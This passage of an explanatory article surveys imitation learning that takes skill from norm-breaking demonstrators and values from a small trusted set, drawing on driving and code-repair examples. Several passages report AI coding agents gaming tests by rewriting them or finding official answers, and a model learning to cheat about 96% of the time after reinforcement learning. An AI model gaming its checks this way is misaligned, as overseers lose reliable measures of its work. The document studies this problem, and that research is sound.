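# Learning skill from some demonstrators and values from others

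## The problem of learning from two kinds of demonstrator

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from examples of someone doing it. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), engineers use it when they have expert examples and find it hard to write down a precise goal, or when learning by trial and error would be unsafe. Robots learn to grasp and walk this way, cars learn to steer, and language models learn to write by predicting text that people wrote. The usual assumption is that the examples come from an expert whom the learner should copy in full.

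People often don't want a learner to copy everything a demonstrator does. Those who do a task best may break its rules, and those who keep the rules may be few or slow. The learner then needs to get competence from one group and standards of conduct from another. The *skilled source* is the group it should learn competence from, and the *trusted set* is the small set of examples whose conduct it should adopt. A *norm violation* is conduct that breaks a rule the learner ought to keep, whether a law, a safety limit or the intent of a task.

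Suppose a company has driving logs from ninety commuters who handle their cars well. They merge into small gaps and anticipate traffic, but they also speed and cut in. The company also has logs from ten other drivers who obey every speed limit but brake too soon and hesitate at junctions. It wants a car that merges like the ninety and obeys the law like the ten.

Suppose a software firm has thousands of transcripts in which a capable language model repairs programs. Automatic tests check each repair, and in many transcripts the model cheated to pass them, either by finding the official answer in the project's history or by rewriting the test. The firm also has a few dozen honest transcripts, mostly of easier problems.

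Both examples are close to real practice. Tesla's *Article 39* filing, an application for European approval of its driver-assistance software, describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Human driving is not always high quality or safe. Before Tesla released version 12 of that software, Teslarati reported that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars may copy human habits that don't strictly follow the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

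*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts by AI agents at coding tasks. On SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, it confirmed cheating on 24% of the passed tasks it compared for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 73% for its later Fable 5 and 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The rates were much lower for the newest models, at 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra, though test conditions were not equal across models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) blocked all access to the answers, but nearly every frontier model in the test still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems.

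### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A *demonstration* is a record of someone doing a task, which a learner uses as an example. For example, a driving log pairs each situation on the road (the *state*) with what the driver did (the *action*). A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each state. At an amber light with a van close behind, it might give braking a probability of 70% and driving on 30%.

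*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to get a policy. It trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, so a cloned car speeds up where the commuters sped up. Given a dataset $D$ of states $s$ and actions $a$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right],$$

a quantity that is small when the policy gives high probability to what the drivers really did. According to *RedLight-VLA* (2026), imitation of this general kind is the standard approach for end-to-end driving systems, in which one network goes from sensors to a planned path. Nothing in the formula refers to a rule. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) makes the same complaint about learned driving planners: their training objective leaves traffic regulations out, so they comply only implicitly or because engineers filter the planned paths afterwards.

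Cloning also suffers from *compounding error*, in which a small mistake takes the learner into a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes worse mistakes. Suppose a cloned car drifts half a metre towards the verge. There is no example in the logs of a good driver recovering from that position, so the car's next prediction is worse. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound. If the clone picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, its loss over a task of $H$ steps can grow as $\epsilon H^2$, up to a ceiling of $H$. With one error per thousand steps and a task of a hundred steps, $\epsilon H^2$ is 10, whereas the loss would be about 0.1 if the clone could recover from each mistake immediately. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve on the $H^2$ rate, even if it can query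 the expert as it learns.

The *state-action distribution* describes how often a policy brings about each pairing of situation and action over whole runs. For the ninety commuters it puts plenty of weight on "short gap, pull in"; for the ten lawful drivers, almost none. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, define it as

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

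where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. Many recent methods try to match this distribution instead of matching actions one at a time, because it also registers where the learner ends up.

A *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and it formally represents what an agent wants. A commuter's reward might be minutes saved, minus something for each near miss. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue. From a log full of late merges, it might infer that a driver values time over other people's comfort. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, which limits the method's ability to separate what people want from how well they achieve it.

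### Language models as imitators of a crowd

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. For the coding model, this text would include public code of every quality, including other people's shortcuts. *Midtraining* comes next and uses chosen documents, such as well-kept software projects. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which would normally include the firm's repair transcripts.

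The stages differ greatly in size. The smaller models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source language models, pretrain on about 22 trillion tokens. Midtraining then continues with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens that are more carefully curated. Fine-tuning sets are often orders of magnitude smaller still, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. Developers commonly finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned reward.

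Pretraining is therefore behavioural cloning from many demonstrators. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that a language model "is not even trained to mimic a person". It imitates many specialists, and the context helps determine which of them it resembles. For example, it may answer a question about cryptography much as a cryptographer would.

A model trained on many demonstrators can become more skilled than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess transcripts, and it sometimes outplayed every player in its data. They prove that sampling at low temperature, which means favouring the model's most probable moves, can produce this effect. Roughly, individual players blunder in different ways, so choosing the move most favoured across players avoids most of the blunders. This does little to improve conduct, because faults that most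 demonstrators share remain. For example, if most drivers speed on a given road, speeding is the most probable action there.

### Why the obvious answers fail

Suppose the driving company simply clones all its logs, or just those of the ninety good drivers. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested a cloned policy against the UK Highway Code's rule on safe speed. The policy kept the rule every time in clear weather and on wet roads, but only 43.6% of the time on ice. According to the paper, the clone matched its demonstrations well, but the demonstrations broke the rule. Seo and colleagues found the same problem across 38 simulated robot and driving tasks, where clones of high-performing runs stayed within the safety limit on only 5.

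Copied violations can also be hard to see at first. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle that a model can either solve or beat by editing the files that pose and check it. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model than the ones they meant to train, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. Models fine-tuned on this set almost never cheated. But after reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated about 96% of the time. The same model did not learn to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without first training on the copied solutions. Not every model was so susceptible (Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero), but fewer than two hundred bad examples did quite a lot of damage to Qwen, and all of them had passed an ordinary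 quality filter.

Learning from the trusted set alone worked poorly when Seo and colleagues tried it on a real wheeled robot. An operator steered the robot past two obstacles in ten fast, risky runs and ten slow, careful ones. A clone of the careful runs took 36.0 seconds to reach the goal on its successful trials, against 16 to 17 seconds for most methods that also used the fast runs. It failed two trials in ten and, more surprisingly, still spent 3.8% of its time too close to an obstacle. Ten demonstrations were apparently too few to teach even caution, plausibly because the clone's errors compounded. The problem is worse in traffic, since *RedLight-VLA* points out that events governed by traffic rules are rare in driving logs. Ten lawful drivers will have met very few of the odd junctions where it is difficult to obey the law. Similarly, the software firm's honest transcripts contain hardly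 any hard problems, so a clone of them would have no solved hard problems to learn from.

If the two groups are pooled, a policy that can only predict a single typical action, plus some noise, learns the average of what they do. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), experts pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the clone steers between the two and hits it. Averaging speeds has a milder effect. If ninety skilled drivers do 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and ten other drivers do 50, the clone does 68, which is still illegal and slightly slower than the skilled drivers. Speed is a relevant example because valid driving behaviours differ largely in speed and much less in path, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026).

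Better models avoid the literal average. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) lists several types of policy that can keep "left" and "right" as separate options. But a perfect clone of pooled data is still a blend of its sources:

$$\pi_{\text{pool}}(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi_{\text{skilled}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi_{\text{trusted}}(a \mid s),$$

where $w(s)$ is the share of the pooled examples of situation $s$ that came from the skilled source. On an ordinary road with ninety fast drivers and ten slow ones, the clone speeds about nine times in ten. At a tight gap in fast traffic, which only the fast drivers ever attempt, $w(s)$ is 1 and the trusted set has no influence at all. The trusted examples therefore count for least exactly where the skilled drivers take risks that the careful ones never take.

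### What the learner knows about each example

The missing ingredient is information about which examples, or which parts of them, deserve copying. It can come in several forms.

| Information with each example | Driving | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Its source | Whether one of the ninety or one of the ten was driving | Whether the able model or an honest author wrote the transcript |
| A label for violations | A reviewer marks the clip where the car ran a red light | A reviewer marks the transcript where the model edited a test |
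| A score | Points for progress, penalties for risk, at each moment | The share of hidden tests that the repair passes |
| Nothing | Raw logs | Code from the open web |

Methods differ mainly in which of these they need, and each has a drawback. The source of a demonstration is easy to record, because whoever collects the data usually knows it, but it is a coarse guide, since a fast driver may obey the law for most of a journey. Seo and colleagues rely on source alone, with one safe set, one high-performing set and a larger unlabelled pool. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) points out that SafeDICE, an earlier method, needs explicit labels on the unwanted demonstrations.

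Labels take a lot of human work and reflect the priorities of whoever commissions them. Reuters (2026) described an office in Utah where hundreds of Tesla workers annotate good and bad driving in clips from the company's cars. Five former employees said the clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and managers treated it as a low-priority problem. A learner trained on those labels would get a fairly weak signal about speed limits.

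Scores carry the most information, but somebody has to design them. In the Highway Code study, further training with rule-based rewards raised compliance on ice from 43.6% to 100%, but results in the scenarios for another rule improved by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

A learner can find structure in demonstrations even with no information about the demonstrators. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes experiments that separated driving styles in unlabelled demonstrations by four classes of driver. But this doesn't determine which style the learner should adopt, so someone still has to identify the lawful one.

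### Performance, violations and the curve between them

Judging whether a learner has succeeded takes two measurements, because cheating often raises the task score. Performance is how well the learner does the task, and violation is how often it breaks a norm. If $r$ scores progress at each step and $c$ counts harm, then performance and violation are the averages of $r$ and $c$, respectively, under the state-action distribution $d_\pi$.

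The performance measure must not give credit for violations, or a drop in cheating can look like a loss of skill. In Luo and colleagues' audit, Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this problem by separating passing the test from getting the arithmetic right, and they count a run as cheating when it passes the test but gets the arithmetic wrong. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, show the model one test and hide two others. They count a program as correct if it passes all three and as a hack if it passes only the visible one.

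The violation measure depends on whose rule is used. In a filing, Tesla asks regulators to let its cars exceed the detected speed limit when that suits the surrounding traffic. Tesla reports that in a sample of 708 European cases of speeding, the car drove at or below the median speed of the traffic around it in 98% of the high-speed cases. All 708 cases violate the posted limit, but nearly all would be acceptable under Tesla's proposed standard. No learning method can settle that disagreement, and a trusted set settles it only by including one kind of driver and leaving out the other.

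Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its rate of violations on the horizontal axis and its performance on the vertical axis. The *trade-off curve* joins the best performance available at each rate of violation. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a few such points for coding models of 2025. It altered tests to contradict the written task, so a model could pass an altered task only by cheating. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised honest performance on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the altered ones from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance. On one set of tasks, however, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% with no statistically significant change in ordinary performance, so a model that cheats a lot may be far below its curve.

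Given one fast, risky policy and one slow, safe policy, a simple baseline is to choose between them at random before each journey. Varying the odds gives every average result on the straight line between the two, with no further learning, so a method meant to combine skill and values ought to land above that line. On nine simulated driving tasks, Seo and colleagues' clone of the high-performing runs scored 0.76 for performance with a safety cost of 1.68, where 1 is the limit. A rival method that stays close to the safe runs scored 0.33 at a safety cost of 0.28. At a safety cost of 0.69, choosing between these two at random would score about 0.46, and DexDICE, Seo and colleagues' own method, scored 0.50, which is a small gain. On eight other simulated robot tasks, DexDICE beat both alternatives on both measures, scoring 0.59 at a safety cost of 0.63, against 0.57 at 1.47 for the clone and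 0.46 at 1.02 for the rival method.

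## Why behaviour alone does not show which part is skill and which is values

To learn the commuters' skill without their speeding, a learner has to decide which parts of their driving are skill, and the logs don't show this. A commuter who does 70 km/h in a 50 zone may handle the car very well and not care about the limit. Another may mean to obey the limit but misjudge their speed. Both leave the same log, but a car that perfectly carried out each driver's intentions would exceed the limit for the first and obey it for the second.

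Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the problem exact. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy that an observer sees:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The ninety commuters follow $p_S(R_S)$ and the ten lawful drivers follow $p_T(R_T)$. The driving company wants $p_S(R_T)$, the commuters' planner applied to the lawful drivers' reward, but it observes only the two resulting policies. This is a bit like knowing the products $ab$ and $cd$ and wanting $ad$.

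### One speeding driver, several explanations

Suppose a commuter can drive at 50, 60 or 70 km/h on a clear road with a limit of 50, and always drives at 70. All the rows below explain this equally well.

| Planner | Reward for 50, 60 and 70 km/h | What a rational car would do with that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 0, 2, 3 | Drive at 70 |
| Picks the worst option | 0, −2, −3 | Drive at 50 |
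| Does 70 out of habit, whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0 | Anything at all |
| Aims for the best option, but believes that 70 is 50 | 3, 1, 0 | Drive at 50 |

The perverse planner in the second row is consistent with everything in the log, even though it looks absurd. More logs wouldn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation cannot rule out any reward, because for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

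The possible cost is large. Define the regret of a policy, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$, as the gap between the best achievable return under $R$ and the return that $\pi$ achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards, which shows that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

Whatever policy the learner chooses, it is at least half as bad as the worst possible policy under some reward that fits the behaviour perfectly.

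This ambiguity differs from an older one in inverse reinforcement learning, which arises even when the demonstrator is perfectly rational. Some of the older ambiguity is harmless, since doubling a reward or adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. The rest comes from seeing the demonstrator in too few environments, and experiments can reduce it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose how actions lead to outcomes and watch the demonstrator respond. A small (logarithmic) number of such experiments is enough to reconstruct the reward as far as theory allows. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observing several experts who act in environments with different dynamics, or who discount the future differently, can in some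 cases reveal the reward up to a constant, though in others no number of experts is enough.

These results assume a known planner, usually an optimal one. If the company knew that a commuter was rational, it could learn a lot about their values by watching them drive on ice, on hills and on an empty motorway. If it didn't know how the commuter planned, it would learn much less, because the habit explanation can include a habit for ice.

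### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

An obvious way to try to rule out perverse planners is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

1. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also generate it, because one can run the planner on the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
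2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code produce a bad explanation. One is a planner that ignores its input, together with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward. Flipping the sign of that reward and making the planner seek the lowest value gives a third. All of these are within a few lines of the shortest explanation possible.
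3. The same trick works on the correct explanation. Flipping the signs of its planner and its reward costs almost nothing, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a driver wants from its exact opposite.
4. The explanation that people would endorse is probably a good deal longer than the bad ones, so a preference for simplicity would choose a bad one.

The first three steps assume that the programming language has short expressions for basic operations like "take the maximum" and "flip the sign". The result would fail in a language designed so that the right explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann consider some repairs, with little success. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the bad explanations above, but a combination that uses the habit explanation in some situations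 and the obedient reward in others can still meet the requirement.

Step 4 is a conjecture with qualitative support. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, which takes a lot of detail. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple recipe for separating aims from errors. But a complicated explanation may still be the shortest one available. If people act as they do because they pursue aims imperfectly, a program that represents the aims and the imperfections might be the most compact way to generate their behaviour. This is a reasonable objection to step 4, but it is weaker against step 3, because the reversed explanation would still be only slightly longer than the right one. If the right one were ten bits shorter, a strict simplicity rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would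 favour it by a thousand to one. However, changing the programming language can easily shift lengths by ten bits in either direction.

Looking inside the person may not help either. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. Someone could tell the two cases apart by examining her algorithm, but only if they already knew which part of it represents the odds and which represents Bob's manner. In a later talk, Armstrong pointed out that if someone erased the labels from a complete diagram of an agent, they could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the diagram would still fit.

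### Learning the planner from known rewards

The trusted set adds someone's assurance that certain conduct is right, which no log contains. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a learner can infer from this kind of information. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks and that the learner knows the true reward for some of them. The learner can then use those tasks to work out how the demonstrator plans, and use that to interpret the demonstrator's behaviour in the others.

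Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators in small mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned optimally. The others included a myopic planner that considered only nearby rewards, an overconfident one that underestimated the risk of slipping, and noisy versions that often chose worse moves. For each demonstrator, they used behaviour in 7,000 mazes with known rewards to train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's moves from a maze and its rewards. They then froze the network and, for 1,000 further mazes, adjusted a guessed reward until the network's output matched the demonstrator's moves. They scored each guess by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the true reward the resulting plan collected.

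The learned planner, trained with seven thousand known rewards, recovered 89.5% of the available reward on average. Assuming that every demonstrator was optimal recovered 67.0%, and assuming *Boltzmann rationality*, under which a person picks better actions with higher probability, recovered 79.7%. A version with no known rewards recovered almost as much as the first, 86.4%, by assuming instead that demonstrators were close to competent. It started from a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

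Without that starting point, the same joint training recovered 2.6%. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed in place, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, against 62.0% for the version with known rewards. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the learner found a planner and a reward that together predicted the behaviour well even though the reward was nearly useless.

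Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about their method, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised recovery for the optimal demonstrator from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact planner did better for all six noise-free demonstrators but worse for five of the six noisy ones.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by skipping the planner and training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. The network came close to the maximum score on the same mazes. The researchers also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object, using demonstrations in which the arm only gestured towards the goal. Training on the inferred rewards moved the object 82% of the way to its goal, compared with 90% for training on the true reward and no progress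 for ordinary imitation. So very poor demonstrations are fine if the relation between behaviour and aim is stable and the learner has seen enough examples of it.

The method can need many examples. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward-labelled states each. On a harder set of demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced progress on the pick-and-place task to 2%. When the labels didn't cover situations that the trained policy later explored, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit. The method also requires demonstrators to behave the same way when it is used as they did during training.

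This last requirement is a problem for the driving company. If it knows what the ten lawful drivers want, it can learn how *they* plan, but it can't use that planner to interpret the commuters, who are better drivers. It needs a record of the commuters driving with a known aim, for example on a test route with an examiner in the passenger seat. The software firm could similarly collect the capable model's repairs on tasks where the model can't see or edit the tests and can't look up the answers. Such records would show skill applied to an acceptable aim, which is roughly what the company and the firm originally wanted, but a trusted set of other people's work doesn't contain them.

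### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Another approach estimates the reward and the quality of each demonstrator at the same time. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, call their method IRLEED. It assumes that all demonstrators share a true reward $\theta$, and that demonstrator $i$ acts according to

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big),$$

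where $Q$ is the long-run value of an action. The *precision* $\beta_i$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the actions they think best, and the deviation $\epsilon_i$ measures how far the reward they pursue departs from the shared one. The method fits all of these together and gives more weight to precise demonstrators. It needs to know who produced which demonstration but not who is good.

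Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with demonstrators that were both imprecise and biased. IRLEED's policy scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while a standard method that treats all demonstrations alike scored 0.68 times as much. In the Atari game Qbert, adding recordings of human players to a simulated expert's play raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336 but barely improved the standard method's score.

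These demonstrators were all trying to do the same thing, which makes their case easier than the commuters'. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among the best-fitting solutions, but not that it is the only one. The method could also set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by their deviations from it. They discourage this by penalising large deviations, but when most demonstrators share a vice, the penalty pulls the shared reward towards that vice. Suppose a single number measures how much a driver prefers speed to legality, and it is 1 for each commuter and 0 for each lawful driver. If all are equally precise, the shared value that minimises the squared deviations is the average, 0.9. The method would then treat a strong preference for speed as the true reward and the lawful drivers as people who have misunderstood it.

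The company could resolve this ambiguity if it knew which drivers to trust. If it sets the lawful drivers' deviations to zero, the shared value becomes 0 and the commuters' speeding counts as their deviation. This choice fits the data no better than the other.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the model of how people err. The user declares a bound $b_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return, and the method keeps every reward $r$ that is consistent with all the bounds:

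$$\max_{d}\ r^\top d \;-\; r^\top d_k\ \le\ b_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Here $d_k$ is the demonstrator's state-action distribution, and the maximum is over all achievable ones. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had shown that watching weaker agents alongside one optimal expert greatly reduces the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues prove that the optimal expert is unnecessary if the weaker agents together cover enough of the task. In one experiment, twenty demonstrators crossed a grid with twenty hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one. The best route under the inferred reward fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all twenty. The shortfall for a standard method stayed at about 0.55.

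This is encouraging for combining partial skills, but when demonstrators break rules, the bounds implicitly depend on a judgement about how much those violations matter. Each bound limits how far a demonstrator falls short of the best return under the reward the learner is trying to infer. If that reward penalises speeding heavily, the commuters fall far short, so an accurate bound for them is loose and their driving rules out few possible rewards. Setting a tight bound would mean assuming that speeding hardly matters.

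### When clumsiness looks like a preference

A learner makes the opposite mistake with the trusted set if it assumes that the ten lawful drivers drive optimally. It then has to find a reward that makes braking early and hesitating at junctions optimal, so it infers that the drivers value slowness. Adding the commuters' skill would then make things worse, because the car would treat hesitation as a goal and use that skill to achieve it.

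When Shah and colleagues assumed that a merely noisy demonstrator was optimal, they recovered only 8.5% of the reward, compared with 91.4% using the learned planner. Beliaev and Pedarsani show a similar effect on a small grid with rewards in three corners. The demonstrators' errors led them to visit one corner too often, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assigned that corner too much reward. IRLEED removed this distortion.

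Uneven attention can have the same effect. A lawful driver concentrating on the speedometer may leave a huge gap in front of the car without having any preference about its size. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot requests extra demonstrations in which the person attends to a feature that the first set left unclear. It then treats these as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others.

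Errors can also be informative when the learner knows what kind they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so their choice doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

A learner that can't tell clumsiness from preference can hedge between the two. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a set of candidate rewards under which the demonstrator does well, though not necessarily best, and train the policy whose worst regret across the set is smallest. Suppose the candidates for a junction are "slowness is good" and "slowness is clumsiness". Approaching at 30, 40 or 50 km/h might have regrets of 0, 1 and 4 under the first and 4, 1 and 0 under the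 second, so the method would choose 40. This seems sensible for braking but less suitable for the speed limit, where a compromise between 50 and 70 is still illegal.

### The assumptions, and whose values they contain

These results suggest that the company would have to assume the commuters are good at getting what they want, which rules out the perverse planner and the habit. It would also have to assume that their skill carries over when their aims change, so that someone who merges well at 70 could merge well at 50. It must believe that the lawful drivers behave correctly on the norm in question and that their faults are random or of a known kind. Finally, both groups must share ordinary aims such as arriving and not crashing. The company could then attribute differences in keeping the speed limit to values and differences in smoothness to skill. Methods for inferring hidden constraints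 from careful drivers also need this division.

Small errors in these beliefs may matter a lot. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise theoretical work showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always yields a wrong reward. When actions are continuous, as in steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward's parameters.

These assumptions also raise a problem of principle, because they are themselves value judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Whether early braking is a fault or a courtesy depends partly on who the passenger is. Armstrong gives the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes something the programmer thinks it should have kept. The programmer "fixes the bug", but the filter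 was not objectively broken, and the fix puts the programmer's own values into it.

One reply is that people constantly make such judgements about what others want and where they are being foolish, and often agree. Armstrong hopes that a fairly small number of assumptions would make the large psychological literature on human biases usable, and that the rest would then be easier. But this agreement has limits, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

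A better reply for the company is that it never hoped to avoid value judgements, and made one openly when it chose the ten drivers. The objection is most damaging to attempts to discover what people want by watching them with no guidance, and a trusted set of drivers provides some. But choosing the drivers still doesn't specify which features of their driving made the company trust them, just as a small fine-tuning set can fit two different accounts of what a language model should value. Asking the ten drivers whether they brake early on purpose would probably help, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

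## Using untrusted demonstrations through weights, world models and reusable skills

The driving company's ten trusted drivers can't have shown the car everything it needs to know. The company may also have an archive of logs from people it knows nothing about. Suppose the archive holds 100 unlabelled drives. In 60 the driver is skilled but breaks the law, in 20 the driver is skilled and lawful, and in 20 the driver is slow and lawful, like the trusted ten. The company wants to find the 20 skilled, lawful drives, or at least to learn something from the archive without picking up the drivers' bad habits.

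Some methods copy the parts of the archive that resemble the trusted set. Others use the archive only to learn how the world responds to actions, and still others cut it into short skills and choose among them. All of these methods can pass on the archive's values, though in different ways.

### Weighting examples by their likeness to the trusted set

Behavioural cloning can give examples unequal influence by multiplying each one's loss by a weight $f$:

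$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-f(s,a)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

Giving every example a weight of 1 is ordinary cloning, and giving trusted examples 1 and the rest 0 clones only the trusted set. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method between these two, called DWBC. It takes its weights from a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell which of two datasets an example came from. The discriminator's output $d(s,a)$ is near 1 for examples that look trusted and near 0 for examples that look like the rest of the archive.

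An ordinary classifier would treat everything in the archive as a negative example. If it were powerful enough, it would simply learn which file each moment came from and give 0 to the good drives along with the bad. *Positive-unlabelled learning* corrects for this by treating the archive $U$ as a mixture, in which a share $\eta$ resembles the trusted set $T$ and the rest does not. The learner can't compute the loss on the bad part directly, because it doesn't know which part that is. But it can estimate the loss on the good part from the trusted set, and subtract it:

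$$L(d)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{T}[-\log d]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-d)]\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{T}[-\log(1-d)].$$

The last two terms together estimate the loss on the bad examples alone. The true loss cannot be negative, but with few trusted examples the estimate can be, so *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) sets a lower bound on it. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) instead uses two discriminators. The first picks out archive examples that are very probably bad, and the second trains on those as its negatives.

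The subtraction is valid only if the good examples in the archive look like the trusted ones. That is true of the 20 slow, lawful drives but not the 20 skilled, lawful ones, so the correction does little for the skilled drives.

A discriminator can also learn differences unrelated to conduct. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trusted set that covers only the ends of runs, while the archive covers their beginnings. To make the discriminator less likely to rely on such differences, they also give it the probability that the current policy assigns to each action, and they alternate between training the discriminator and the policy. Training the policy to make the discriminator's task as hard as possible turns out to be another form of weighted cloning, in which an archive example gets the weight $1/(1-d)$. They keep $d$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights run from about 1.1 to 10.

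Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on simulated robots, using ten runs by a skilled policy and a thousand runs of random behaviour. They put some of the skilled runs in the trusted set and hid the others among the random runs in the archive. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, DWBC scored 87.2 with seven trusted runs and three hidden ones, on a scale where the skilled policy scores 100. A clone of the trusted runs scored 74.8 and a clone of the archive 3.1. With one trusted run and nine hidden ones, the clone of the trusted run fell to 24.2 but DWBC still scored 86.7, so it had clearly found most of the hidden runs. DWBC was the best method on 27 of 36 tasks, but another method, which learns a reward, beat it on five of the twelve tasks where the archive held runs of every quality.

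Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, work out how much weighting can help in theory. Their method, ISW-BC, weights each example by how much more common it is in the trusted set than in all the data combined:

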